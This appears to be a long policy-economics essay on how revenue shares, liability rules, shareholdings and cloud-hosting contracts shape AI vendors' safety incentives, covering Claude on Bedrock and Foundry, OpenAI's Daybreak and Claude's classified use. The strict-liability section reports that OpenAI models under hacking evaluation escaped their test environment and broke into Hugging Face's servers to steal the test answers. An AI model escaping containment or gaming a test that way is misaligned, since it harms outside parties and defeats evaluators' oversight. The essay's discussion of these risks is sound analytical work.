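Some customers pay for safer AI. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The provider also builds the model, so it is both owner and vendor.

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each business then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much safety work to do itself, and finally chooses how much to sell. When the AI makes a mistake, only the businesses suffer, through fines or damage to their reputation. The provider still invests in safety because a safer model saves the businesses money, so it can charge them more for access.

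The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive all of the savings. Suppose it has ten business customers, a safety improvement would add $1 million to each one's profit, and the provider can claim half of that in higher subscription fees. The provider would gain $5 million, so it would make the improvement at a cost of $3 million but not $6 million. The customers would together pay $6 million for an improvement worth $10 million to them, but in the model each bargains separately.

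The provider invests even less in safety when it charges by the token, meaning by the amount of text the AI processes, because it keeps less of any added profit. If its customers sell fairly similar products and have as much bargaining power as it does, Tsoy's formula gives the provider 50 cents of each added dollar of profit under a subscription, but only about 33 cents when it charges by the token.

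This argument covers harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also hurts the paying businesses. If the $6 million improvement would also prevent $50 million of expected harm to strangers, but nobody could make the businesses pay for that harm, the provider would make the same decision. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and deals with smaller, more frequent errors. The model also excludes customers who want an AI to help them do harm and would therefore value a safer product less.

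In an appendix, Tsoy accounts for harm to consumers that businesses don't pay for, and finds that this harm doesn't always justify more spending on safety. Safer AI is cheaper to use, so businesses use more of it, and the extra use can cause more accidents if many accidents can't be prevented. This finding concerns how much safety society should want, and gives no reason to think that the market will provide that much.

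### Strict liability for AI developers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. The legal scholar Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face might struggle to win a negligence case. It would have to establish what reasonable care means when developers themselves can't verify whether a model pursues the goals they intended, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

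Weil proposes strict liability instead. The law already applies it to activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. If it applied to leading AI developers, victims wouldn't need to prove that a developer had been careless, and the developer would have a reason to look for the cheapest way to cut the risk. This answers part of the third premise, since the court wouldn't need to know how much effort the developer had made. Victims would still have to find out whose AI did the damage, which took some time in the Hugging Face case.

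The idea gained unusually broad support that autumn. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and the former antitrust official Lina Khan all endorsed holding AI companies liable in some form, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* Not all of them called for strict liability. Khan argued that existing law already covers AI companies.

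DT Next's *Product liability* editorial argues that lawsuits forced makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to make their products safer, restrict access to them, or both. But those companies could usually pay for many separate injuries and stay in business, so their example is less informative about a single disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

Weil acknowledges this problem. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, but accepts that some risks are too large to insure. For those he suggests punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose an escaped AI does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the same escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The court could add $100 million to the award, the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. The developer would then pay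 for the risk while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of an event nobody has seen, and lowering the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the extra award to $10 million.

The opponents mostly worry about what developers would do to avoid being sued. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the US free-speech organisation FIRE, objects to broad liability for what chatbots tell people. FIRE expects developers to respond by stopping their models from giving useful information, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom. The earlier calculation supports this worry, because a vendor that receives 20% of revenue but bears all the harm refuses customers it ought to accept. FIRE concedes that an AI that acts in the world may raise different legal questions from one that answers a question, so its argument is weaker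 against liability for hacking than against liability for advice.

*How Should AI Liability Work?* makes the broader objection that liability for accidents could halt software-driven progress. It credits software, which has largely avoided such liability, with much of America's recent growth. It also cites COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches, for which the government limited liability. These examples show that innovation and limited liability often occur together, but not how much innovation would have happened without the limits, or who paid for the accidents.

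Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' markets. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download can't control what people do with it and may earn nothing from their use, so strict liability would give it a strong reason to stop. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether open models do more good than harm. People disagree about this partly because they disagree about how dangerous the models are, which a liability rule can't settle.

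Lawmakers had not settled on a rule either. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A rival Senate draft would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care usually makes a company liable only if it was careless, so courts would again have to judge its effort.

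How well liability checks a vendor that hosts another company's model depends on which company the law makes liable. Weil describes state bills in Rhode Island and New York under which the developer pays if no user or intermediary intended the harm or was negligent. A vendor that only hosted the model would apparently escape strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests a rule that might make the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full damages from either.

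In Tsoy's model, dividing a fixed liability differently between the provider and its customers changes the fees but not the amount of safety work. If the provider has to pay more of the damages, it charges its customers more. But this assumes that everyone can pay. If a $500 million vendor alone were liable for $10 billion of harm, the victims would bear most of the loss. If a much richer owner were also liable, victims could collect more, and the owner would have a reason to choose its vendor carefully and check its work. Shavell recommends extending liability in this way to parties that have assets and can control the firm that causes the harm. An owner can control its vendor only if its contract lets it inspect the vendor's work and stop sales.

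## Cloud and security firms that host AI models and sell access to them

Contracts for AI models vary widely in how much they let the model's owner inspect the vendor's work and stop its sales. Amazon runs copies of Claude on machines that Anthropic can't access, while Microsoft has sold access to copies that Anthropic ran itself.

The table compares five arrangements. Bedrock is Amazon's service for using other companies' AI models. Foundry is a similar service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Daybreak is an OpenAI programme that lets approved security firms, such as Palo Alto Networks, sell services built on restricted models. Palantir is a US company that sells data software to military and intelligence agencies.

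| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who admits customers | Who can see their use | Who can cut them off | What the vendor is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, which passes a form to Anthropic | Amazon, through automatic checks | Amazon | A fee on each sale |
| Claude on Foundry (at launch) | Anthropic | Microsoft and Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft and Anthropic | A fee on each sale |
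| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Azure sales, plus a share of OpenAI's revenue |
| Palo Alto Networks under Daybreak | Presumably OpenAI | OpenAI admits the firm, which admits its own clients | Each sees part of it | Palo Alto Networks and OpenAI | Client fees; its terms with OpenAI are not known |
| Claude through Palantir | Palantir, on Amazon's cloud | Palantir and the government | The government, and perhaps Palantir | The government and its suppliers, but not Anthropic | Not known |

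### Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Sales of Claude through cloud companies made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Hindustan Times, citing the prospectus, reported a share of 48% for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through cloud companies.

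Anthropic sets the prices and has its own contract with each of these customers, so it counts the whole sale as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI has complained that this inflates Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic replied that it is the "principal" in the sale, which in accounting means the company that provides the service. The term also fits in its economic sense, because the cloud company is selling on Anthropic's behalf. However, having a contract with these customers doesn't let Anthropic see what they do.

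According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, when an outside developer offers a model through Bedrock, it delivers the model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team can access. The developer can't see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. Amazon uses automated tools to look for abuse. New Claude customers also fill in a form about their planned use, which Amazon shares with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't learn what they do afterwards.

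Google also offers Claude as a managed service on its cloud. Anthropic's documentation advised Amazon and Google customers to keep at least 30 days of their own prompts and answers so that they could investigate misuse. It added that neither the cloud company nor Anthropic would be able to see this record. The record therefore helps a bank investigate misuse by an employee, but doesn't help Anthropic or the cloud company detect misuse by the bank's owners.

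When Microsoft launched its version in November 2025, Claude instead ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Foundry handled access and billing. Microsoft could therefore earn a fee from a questionable customer, but Anthropic could still monitor that customer and cut it off. The third premise, that others cannot fully see how good the vendor's oversight is, is much stronger for Bedrock than for Foundry, though a customer might hardly notice the difference.

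Bedrock's privacy rules meet a legitimate need, since hospitals and law firms don't want an AI developer reading their prompts, and many would refuse to use the service if it did. Monitoring would therefore reduce sales, as the second premise requires. The newsletter thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to data retention problems with Claude Fable, but also to unpopular models and a strong rival.

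### What a cloud company gains from one more customer

Reuters estimated that the clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar of sales in 2025, or roughly $351 million of $2.16 billion. The 2026 rate is harder to work out because Anthropic's channel partners include others besides the three clouds. Its sales, marketing and partnership costs came to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion. If the clouds had received the whole increase, it would equal about 35 cents per dollar of their sales. Their true rate could be well below that, and it may not have changed since 2025.

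The doubtful customer in the earlier example offered $10 million in fees and had a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. If a cloud company gained 16 cents per dollar of fees, it would make $1.6 million from the sale and would refuse it only if it had to pay more than 8% of the harm. At 35 cents, it would make $3.5 million, and the threshold would rise to 17.5%. Customers of that size are rare. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only about 250 customers brought Anthropic more than $10 million a year. Two far larger customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. Cutting off either of them for misuse would have been a serious decision for both Anthropic and any cloud company that collected a fee on that revenue.

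Anthropic also pays the clouds for computing power, but most of that money doesn't depend on how much customers use. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, "regardless of actual usage", according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. An amended filing in November raised the minimum for Google from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Up to the minimum, these payments work like a flat fee, so they could give the clouds another reason to want more customers only if those customers push Anthropic's total use above what it has already agreed to buy.

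The fixed bills affect Anthropic more. It keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. On a $10 million sale through a cloud company that takes 16%, Anthropic would be left with about $6.9 million, more than four times the cloud company's fee. That would rise to $8.4 million if Anthropic had already paid for the computing power and had no other use for it. In this case, Anthropic therefore has a stronger financial reason than the cloud company to accept a doubtful customer.

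One counterweight to these incentives is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a company for failing to strike this balance, so the requirement gives no new legal claim to other people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model.

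For now, the shortage of computing power means that a company loses almost nothing by turning away a doubtful customer if another is waiting, so the second premise is weak. Tom's Hardware notes that, according to Anthropic, customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. This could change quickly. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure, and warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. A company with idle machines and fixed bills would lose much more from each refusal.

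### The clouds as shareholders

Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company whose model they sell. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9% and Google's at 6.6% or more. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of loans that could convert into more shares. Amazon's ownership is limited to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each company can waive its own limit.

A stake of this size can matter far more than the fee. Reuters reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. If Anthropic is worth half that, and the doubtful customer has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that would lower its value by 0.1%, Amazon's expected loss on its shares is $1.8 million, which is more than the $1.6 million fee. The effect is larger for custody. If a theft of the weights would cut Anthropic's value by 5%, or $50 billion, Amazon would lose $4.5 billion, so a precaution that lowered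 the risk of theft by two percentage points would be worth $90 million to Amazon.

These numbers are the best argument that cloud companies are safer vendors than the payoff formula suggests. A cloud company that weighs all its interests should be stricter with customers than one that earns only a fee. But the employees who deal with a customer may not do so. A salesperson whose bonus depends on cloud revenue gets nothing for protecting the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic, and the loss from any one customer is too small for an executive to notice.

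Even as shareholders, the clouds have interests that differ from Anthropic's. Amazon and Google build competing models, and some customers who left Claude after a scandal would probably buy from them instead. Once Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange, the clouds may be able to reduce their stakes, and a vendor that has sold its shares would again earn only a fee. The clouds' shares carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. The clouds therefore can't use a shareholder vote to press Anthropic to admit more customers or to be more careful.

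Google can also encourage growth through its promise of up to $20 billion in further finance for Anthropic. As Zinner explains, Google can defer some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which could give Anthropic a reason to avoid refusing customers near the end of a poor year. The pressure is probably slight so far, since Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets and had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Amazon's promise of up to $15 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity, so it rewards building data centres more directly than approving customers.

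A model's owner would want to leave a careless host, but Anthropic can end its computing agreements with Amazon, Google or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner. A bad security lapse might qualify, but being slow to read access logs probably wouldn't. Anthropic might be able to withdraw Claude from a cloud's catalogue and keep paying for the computers, though it would lose the sales. By comparison, the US government could replace USEC as its uranium agent on 30 days' notice. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, another supplier of computing power, are closer to this, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027.

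Cloud companies also hold a good deal of Anthropic's money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it, or about $545 million. When Amazon's loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. An owner would normally fine a vendor for poor oversight by withholding part of its pay, but here the vendor collects the customer's payment and deducts its own fee before the owner receives any of it.

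### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

Azure's service for OpenAI's models is closer to the vendor in the running example than any of the Claude contracts, because Microsoft both sells access to the models and guards against their misuse. It runs the models in its own environment, separately from OpenAI's services, and decides which customers may use them. In 2025, its documentation described automatic filters and a system that could store suspicious prompts and answers for up to 30 days for Microsoft's staff to review. Customers with sensitive data could apply to have the storage and human review switched off. Microsoft decided on these applications, so it earned money from the same customers it could exempt from human review.

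Microsoft makes money from OpenAI's models in two ways. OpenAI gives it a share of revenue, which press reports put at 20%, including money from sales in which Microsoft has no role, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. Microsoft also earns money when its own customers use OpenAI's models on Azure. It used to pass some of that on to OpenAI, but the two companies ended those payments in April 2026. If a customer now pays Microsoft $10 million for an OpenAI model, Microsoft seems to keep all of it except running costs. That makes the Azure business more like a concession than a revenue share, and the first premise, that pay rises with access, holds strongly.

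OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 under the April agreement, but the companies capped the total. The cap affects Microsoft's incentive to increase OpenAI's sales, even though its percentage stays the same. If Microsoft expects the total to stay below the cap, an extra $10 million of OpenAI revenue is worth $2 million to it. If it expects OpenAI to reach the cap anyway, an extra sale only brings the money forward a little.

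The April agreement also stopped the revenue share from depending on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the previous agreement, from October 2025, the payments would have lasted until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Microsoft would have lost income when the panel confirmed this, so it had a financial reason to dispute the finding, whether or not it would have done so.

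When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft also owned about 27% of it. Like Amazon's stake in Anthropic, this gives Microsoft a strong incentive to prevent a theft or a scandal that investors would notice.

### Insiders at the cloud companies

Theft by a vendor's own employees can be the hardest to stop, because they control the machines. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 required the company to protect its most capable models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights.

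In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not keeping this commitment. The weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own or control such data centres, employ many skilled security staff and compete with Anthropic. Habryka thought that if executives at one of them ordered a team to copy the weights, Anthropic probably couldn't stop it.

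Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the required protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions for them. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners.

Anthropic's policy promised protection against a rival's espionage team but not against insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, so the dispute depends largely on which group a cloud company's engineer belongs to. Clinton's reply doesn't settle this, because Anthropic could apply the same policy everywhere and still treat the host's staff as insiders. Outsiders can't easily check the protections because the details are confidential, and publishing them might help thieves.

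There is no public evidence that any of the three companies has tried to take the weights. A cloud company that stole from a customer would risk its whole business, since banks and governments trust it with their data. The theft would also reduce the value of the Anthropic shares that all three companies hold. These risks deter executives more than they deter a single engineer who might sell a copy for his own benefit. Giving the company a share of revenue deters him only if it motivates the company to watch its staff more closely.

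### Security firms in the Daybreak programme

OpenAI restricts its most capable hacking models because a tool that finds weaknesses in a company's network can also help someone break into it. Many ordinary businesses can't use these models directly, but they can hire an approved security firm that does.

Palo Alto Networks was among the first large firms to offer such a service, according to the technology news site The Stack. It announced that its Unit 42 team would use GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of the restricted models, to test clients' defences. The model had not been available for commercial use until OpenAI expanded the Daybreak programme that week. The Stack describes a segregated market in which only selected vendors may sell the most advanced protection against the models' abilities.

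The security firm doesn't need the model's weights because it can send its requests to OpenAI, so OpenAI does most of the guarding. But a successful test produces a list of ways into the client's network, which the firm must protect because a thief who obtained it would hardly need the model. The firm must also confirm that the client owns the network, since a criminal could otherwise order a "test" of somebody else's.

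When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier restricted model, in April 2026, it warned that customers who came through other companies' platforms might face limits. It said that it has less direct knowledge of who the user is on those platforms, what systems they are working on and why. A filter at OpenAI could detect a request to break into a server but might not be able to identify the server's owner. The security firm should know who the owner is, and OpenAI has to rely on the firm's word.

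A firm with exclusive access would lose future profit if OpenAI expelled it. Suppose a doubtful client has a 1% chance of misusing a test, and OpenAI would trace half of such cases and expel the firm. Under the earlier condition for refusing a customer, *mqW > g*, the firm would refuse this client only if the future profit at stake (*W*) were more than 200 times the gain from the client (*g*). If the firm earns the same on every job, it would refuse when expulsion would mean losing more than 200 future jobs.

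Limiting the number of approved firms raises the profit on each job, but this increases *g* and *W* together and leaves their ratio unchanged. The exception is a client that OpenAI and every careful firm would reject. Scarcity can make such clients the most profitable, because they have nowhere else to go and might pay three times the usual price. At that price, the firm would need 600 future jobs at stake before it refused.

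OpenAI's incentives also depend on how Palo Alto Networks pays it. If OpenAI charges by the amount of text the model processes, it earns more from every test and has the same conflict, though it can still expel a careless partner. If it charges an annual licence fee, it gains nothing from one more client that year and might check its partners more strictly. Some AI developers also sell protection against cyberattacks, so they may compete with the firms they approve.

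### Claude on classified networks

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud in an environment approved for secret data. Anthropic had already written exceptions into its usage rules for selected agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on helping with weapons, disinformation and domestic surveillance. The three companies haven't disclosed how they divide the money.

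Anthropic could write rules for classified use but had few ways to check whether anyone followed them. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic declined to say whether that was true, but said that every use of Claude, by private customers or government, had to comply with its policies.

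The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and fire at targets without a person deciding. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a lawsuit that spring, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation.

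Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, denied in a sworn statement that the company could do this. He wrote that Anthropic had no remote off-switch, that its staff couldn't log in to military systems to change the model, and that it couldn't see what users typed. He said it could supply updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider.

Anthropic had a legal interest in appearing harmless, so its statement calls for some caution. But the statement fits how isolated networks usually work, and in making it the company admitted a lack of control that critics might hold against it. If it is accurate, Anthropic could refuse a use before the model arrived by prohibiting it in the contract, training the model to decline it, or not supplying the model at all, but afterwards it depended on others. For instance, it could train Claude to turn down requests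 for help with domestic surveillance, but it wouldn't learn how often users had asked or whether they had found a way round the refusal.

The third premise holds very strongly here, mainly because of secrecy rather than the vendor's pay. A court or an outside inspector would need permission to examine the logs from the government, which is also the customer. Palantir may know more than Anthropic does, but to disclose misuse it would have to report its most important customer to a supplier, which might be illegal if the details were classified. A developer therefore can't expect to hear about misuse from Palantir.

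The case also provides some of the best evidence for the second premise. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, and its finance chief told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. That estimate helped Anthropic's case, but the contract alone would be a large loss. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said the agreement had similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but critics doubted they would be as binding. A developer that refuses can therefore lose the sale without preventing the use, if a less demanding rival takes the contract.

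### A hypothetical sole custodian

No known source shows that a revenue share has caused a security failure at an AI company or its vendor. The break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, and the Azure and Bedrock contracts are too new and too private to reveal much about how revenue sharing affects security. The following case is therefore hypothetical.

Suppose a developer has built a system much better at hacking and biology than today's models. The developer decides that copies in several clouds would be too easy to steal, so it gives one vendor sole custody and keeps no running copy itself. The vendor approves and monitors customers and receives 20% of what they pay, but owns no shares in the developer. Such a system may not be far off. Rijo reports that Anthropic said in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress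 due to AI.

A single custodian would have advantages. Thieves would have one set of buildings to attack and one staff to bribe, and the vendor could spend more on protecting both. A customer it refused couldn't get the same system from another cloud provider, so the refusal would prevent the misuse. The vendor's share would also give it a reason to pay for guards, as in the earlier theft example.

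The pay premise would hold more strongly for a sole custodian than it does for Amazon or Google. Without shares in the developer, the vendor would have no stake to weigh against its fee, and it would earn from every sale, not only those through its own cloud. Suppose access brings in $20 billion a year, of which the vendor keeps $4 billion. A month's pause to fix a flaw that lets customers get round the safety rules would cost the vendor about $333 million and the developer $1.3 billion. Today, one cloud can suspend a model while others keep serving their customers. A sole custodian would have to cut off everyone, including hospitals and companies that had done nothing wrong, and they would all complain to it at once.

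Relying on a single vendor would also make it harder for anyone else to judge the vendor's work, because there would be nothing to compare it with. A developer that runs its own service knows roughly how much misuse to expect. If a cloud provider reports far less, the developer can ask whether the provider's customers are better behaved or the provider isn't looking. With a single vendor, the developer might within a few years have no staff who knew how to run the system, which would make it slow to judge the vendor and even slower to replace it.

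Whether the liability premise holds depends on the vendor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company are each worth well over $1 trillion, so any of them could pay for $10 billion of harm, though a contract or the law might protect it from having to. A specialist worth $50 billion would bear at most 5% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster.

Even this vendor would refuse some customers. Suppose a customer offers $100 million a year and has a 0.1% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, ten times what the customer pays. The vendor would gain $20 million but have a 0.1% chance of losing the whole company, an expected loss of $50 million, so it would refuse. But investigators would need records the vendor keeps to trace the disaster back to it. If they could do that only one time in three, the vendor's expected loss would fall to about $17 million and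 it would make the sale.

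## Selling protection against a danger one also supplies

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also sell protection against the cyberattacks that their own products can make easier. This conflict differs from the one a revenue share creates, because a vendor that sells protection earns more when people are in more danger, rather than when more people use the asset.

Suppose a vendor hosts an AI tool that finds flaws in software, and the vendor receives 20% of the revenue. The tool would bring in $100 million a year with open access, or $30 million if only approved security firms could use it. Restricting access would therefore reduce the vendor's income from $20 million to $6 million a year, which gives it a financial reason to oppose restrictions.

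Suppose the vendor also sells a service that finds and repairs flaws for clients, and that attackers already have a similar tool from another source. With open access, most companies would check their own software, and the vendor would make $10 million from the service. With restricted access, attackers could search those companies' software but the companies couldn't, so more of them would pay for help and the vendor would make $40 million. Restricting the tool would therefore earn the vendor $30 million more from the service, which outweighs the $14 million.

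If attackers don't have such a tool yet, open access would give it to them. Frightened companies might then buy $60 million of protection, and the vendor would have a financial incentive to allow open access both from selling the tool and from selling protection.

In the payoff formula, this adds a term *D(z(k))*, where *z* is the danger to clients, *k* is again the strictness of use control and *D* is the profit from selling protection. One more unit of strictness then changes the vendor's income by

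*sR′(k) + D′(z)z′(k)*

The first term is negative when stricter rules reduce sales, and *D′(z)* is positive. The sign of *z′(k)* depends on whether the rules mostly keep the tool from attackers or from defenders. A company that restricts a dangerous product therefore hasn't necessarily put safety ahead of profit.

The two conflicts can also create different incentives for guarding the weights. In the earlier example, a theft of the weights cost a vendor with a 20% share $100 million of future income. If the theft also frightened companies into buying $150 million of protection from that vendor, it would gain more than it lost. But few companies would choose a firm that had just lost the weights, so the vendor would gain more safely from a theft at a rival.

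### Tilly's racketeer

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compared the early states of Europe with gangsters who make shopkeepers pay for safety. A racketeer, in his account, produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it. Someone who provides a needed shield but has little control over whether the danger appears is a legitimate protector, especially if they charge no more than their competitors. In an earlier version, *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1982) judged sellers of protection by the "reality and externality of the threat", meaning whether the danger exists and whether it comes from someone else.

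Under this test, Olson's settled bandit was protecting his subjects if they paid him to keep other bandits away, but running a racket if they paid him to leave them alone.

Tilly counted a government as a racketeer to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own activities. His definition doesn't mention intent, so it would include results that nobody wanted. This is too broad for businesses. A carmaker that sells replacement brake pads produces the danger of worn brakes, but brakes wear out whoever makes them. If the carmaker could make the pads last twice as long for an extra dollar, and didn't because it would sell fewer of them, it would be close to a racketeer, even though it never wanted an accident. For a firm that creates a risk unintentionally, it is more useful to ask how much of the danger the firm could remove, at what cost, and whether lost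 sales of protection are part of that cost.

Whether a vendor that sells both the danger and the protection is running a racket will usually be a matter of degree, as Tilly said of protection in general. He also admitted that his essay offered no evidence worthy of the name, so its definition of a racket doesn't prove anything about a particular seller.

### Microsoft and the Wyden complaint

Most companies and government agencies use Windows, so hackers attack it constantly. Microsoft also sells tools to stop these attacks. In January 2023 it said its security business brought in more than $20 billion over the previous 12 months. Its customers also had to pay extra for the logs that exposed the 2023 email intrusion.

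In a September 2025 letter, US senator Ron Wyden (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to hold Microsoft responsible for ransomware attacks. In these attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to release them. His main example was Ascension, a large hospital group. In February 2024, a contractor there clicked a malicious link in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The hackers spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

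They did this with a technique called Kerberoasting. Any user of a Windows network can ask its central server for a "ticket" to a service, and the server encrypts the ticket with a key made from the service account's password. A hacker can take the ticket away and try passwords until one works. If the server uses RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s, each guess is quick. Windows also supported a much stronger method but still accepted RC4 by default.

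Senator Ron Wyden's staff raised the problem with Microsoft in July 2024. That October, the company published technical advice and said it was working on an update to disable RC4, but it hadn't released the update 11 months later. Wyden wrote that Microsoft had built a multibillion-dollar business selling security add-ons instead of delivering secure software, and compared it to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". He argued that customers stay because Microsoft has a near-monopoly. *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*, published by his office, says the company's security failures had not affected its federal contracts either.

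Microsoft replied that it discouraged the use of RC4, which made up less than 0.1% of its traffic, and that disabling it completely would break many customers' systems. It planned to turn RC4 off by default in certain new installations in early 2026, and later announced a wider change for mid-2026.

This is a plausible innocent explanation, since large organisations often run old equipment they can't easily replace. The traffic figure is less reassuring, because a hacker may need only one ticket. The risk of breaking old systems also doesn't explain why Microsoft didn't give its customers the plainer warning that Wyden's staff had asked for.

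The comparison with an arsonist goes further than Wyden's evidence, because he accused Microsoft of negligence and did not show that it had kept RC4 in order to sell more protection. Microsoft can't stop criminals from attacking hospitals, but it could have removed this weakness sooner. Rival security firms limit what Microsoft can charge for protection, which counts in its favour on Tilly's test, but they could not change Windows' default settings.

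### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 partner organisations, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

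According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code, ranks possible flaws and helps write fixes. Open-source projects can use a free scanner, but nobody checks its reports before they reach the projects' volunteer maintainers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026).

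OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. In September, it released its Astra model together with a $1 billion pledge to make defensive tools and training easier to obtain, according to an editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers. OpenAI says that researchers used the model to build working attacks on 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

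In April, OpenAI argued against limiting such tools to a small group of approved partners, while Anthropic favoured tighter control, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Both companies sell protection, and both gave protecting defenders as their reason. By October, Anthropic had also moved to a system in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

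OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to make money from cybersecurity. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, predicted that it would become a "huge business" for the company over the next two years, and Anthropic's prospectus called it "one of our most important near-term opportunities", according to Hindustan Times' *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in*. Companies spent $150 billion on security software in 2025.

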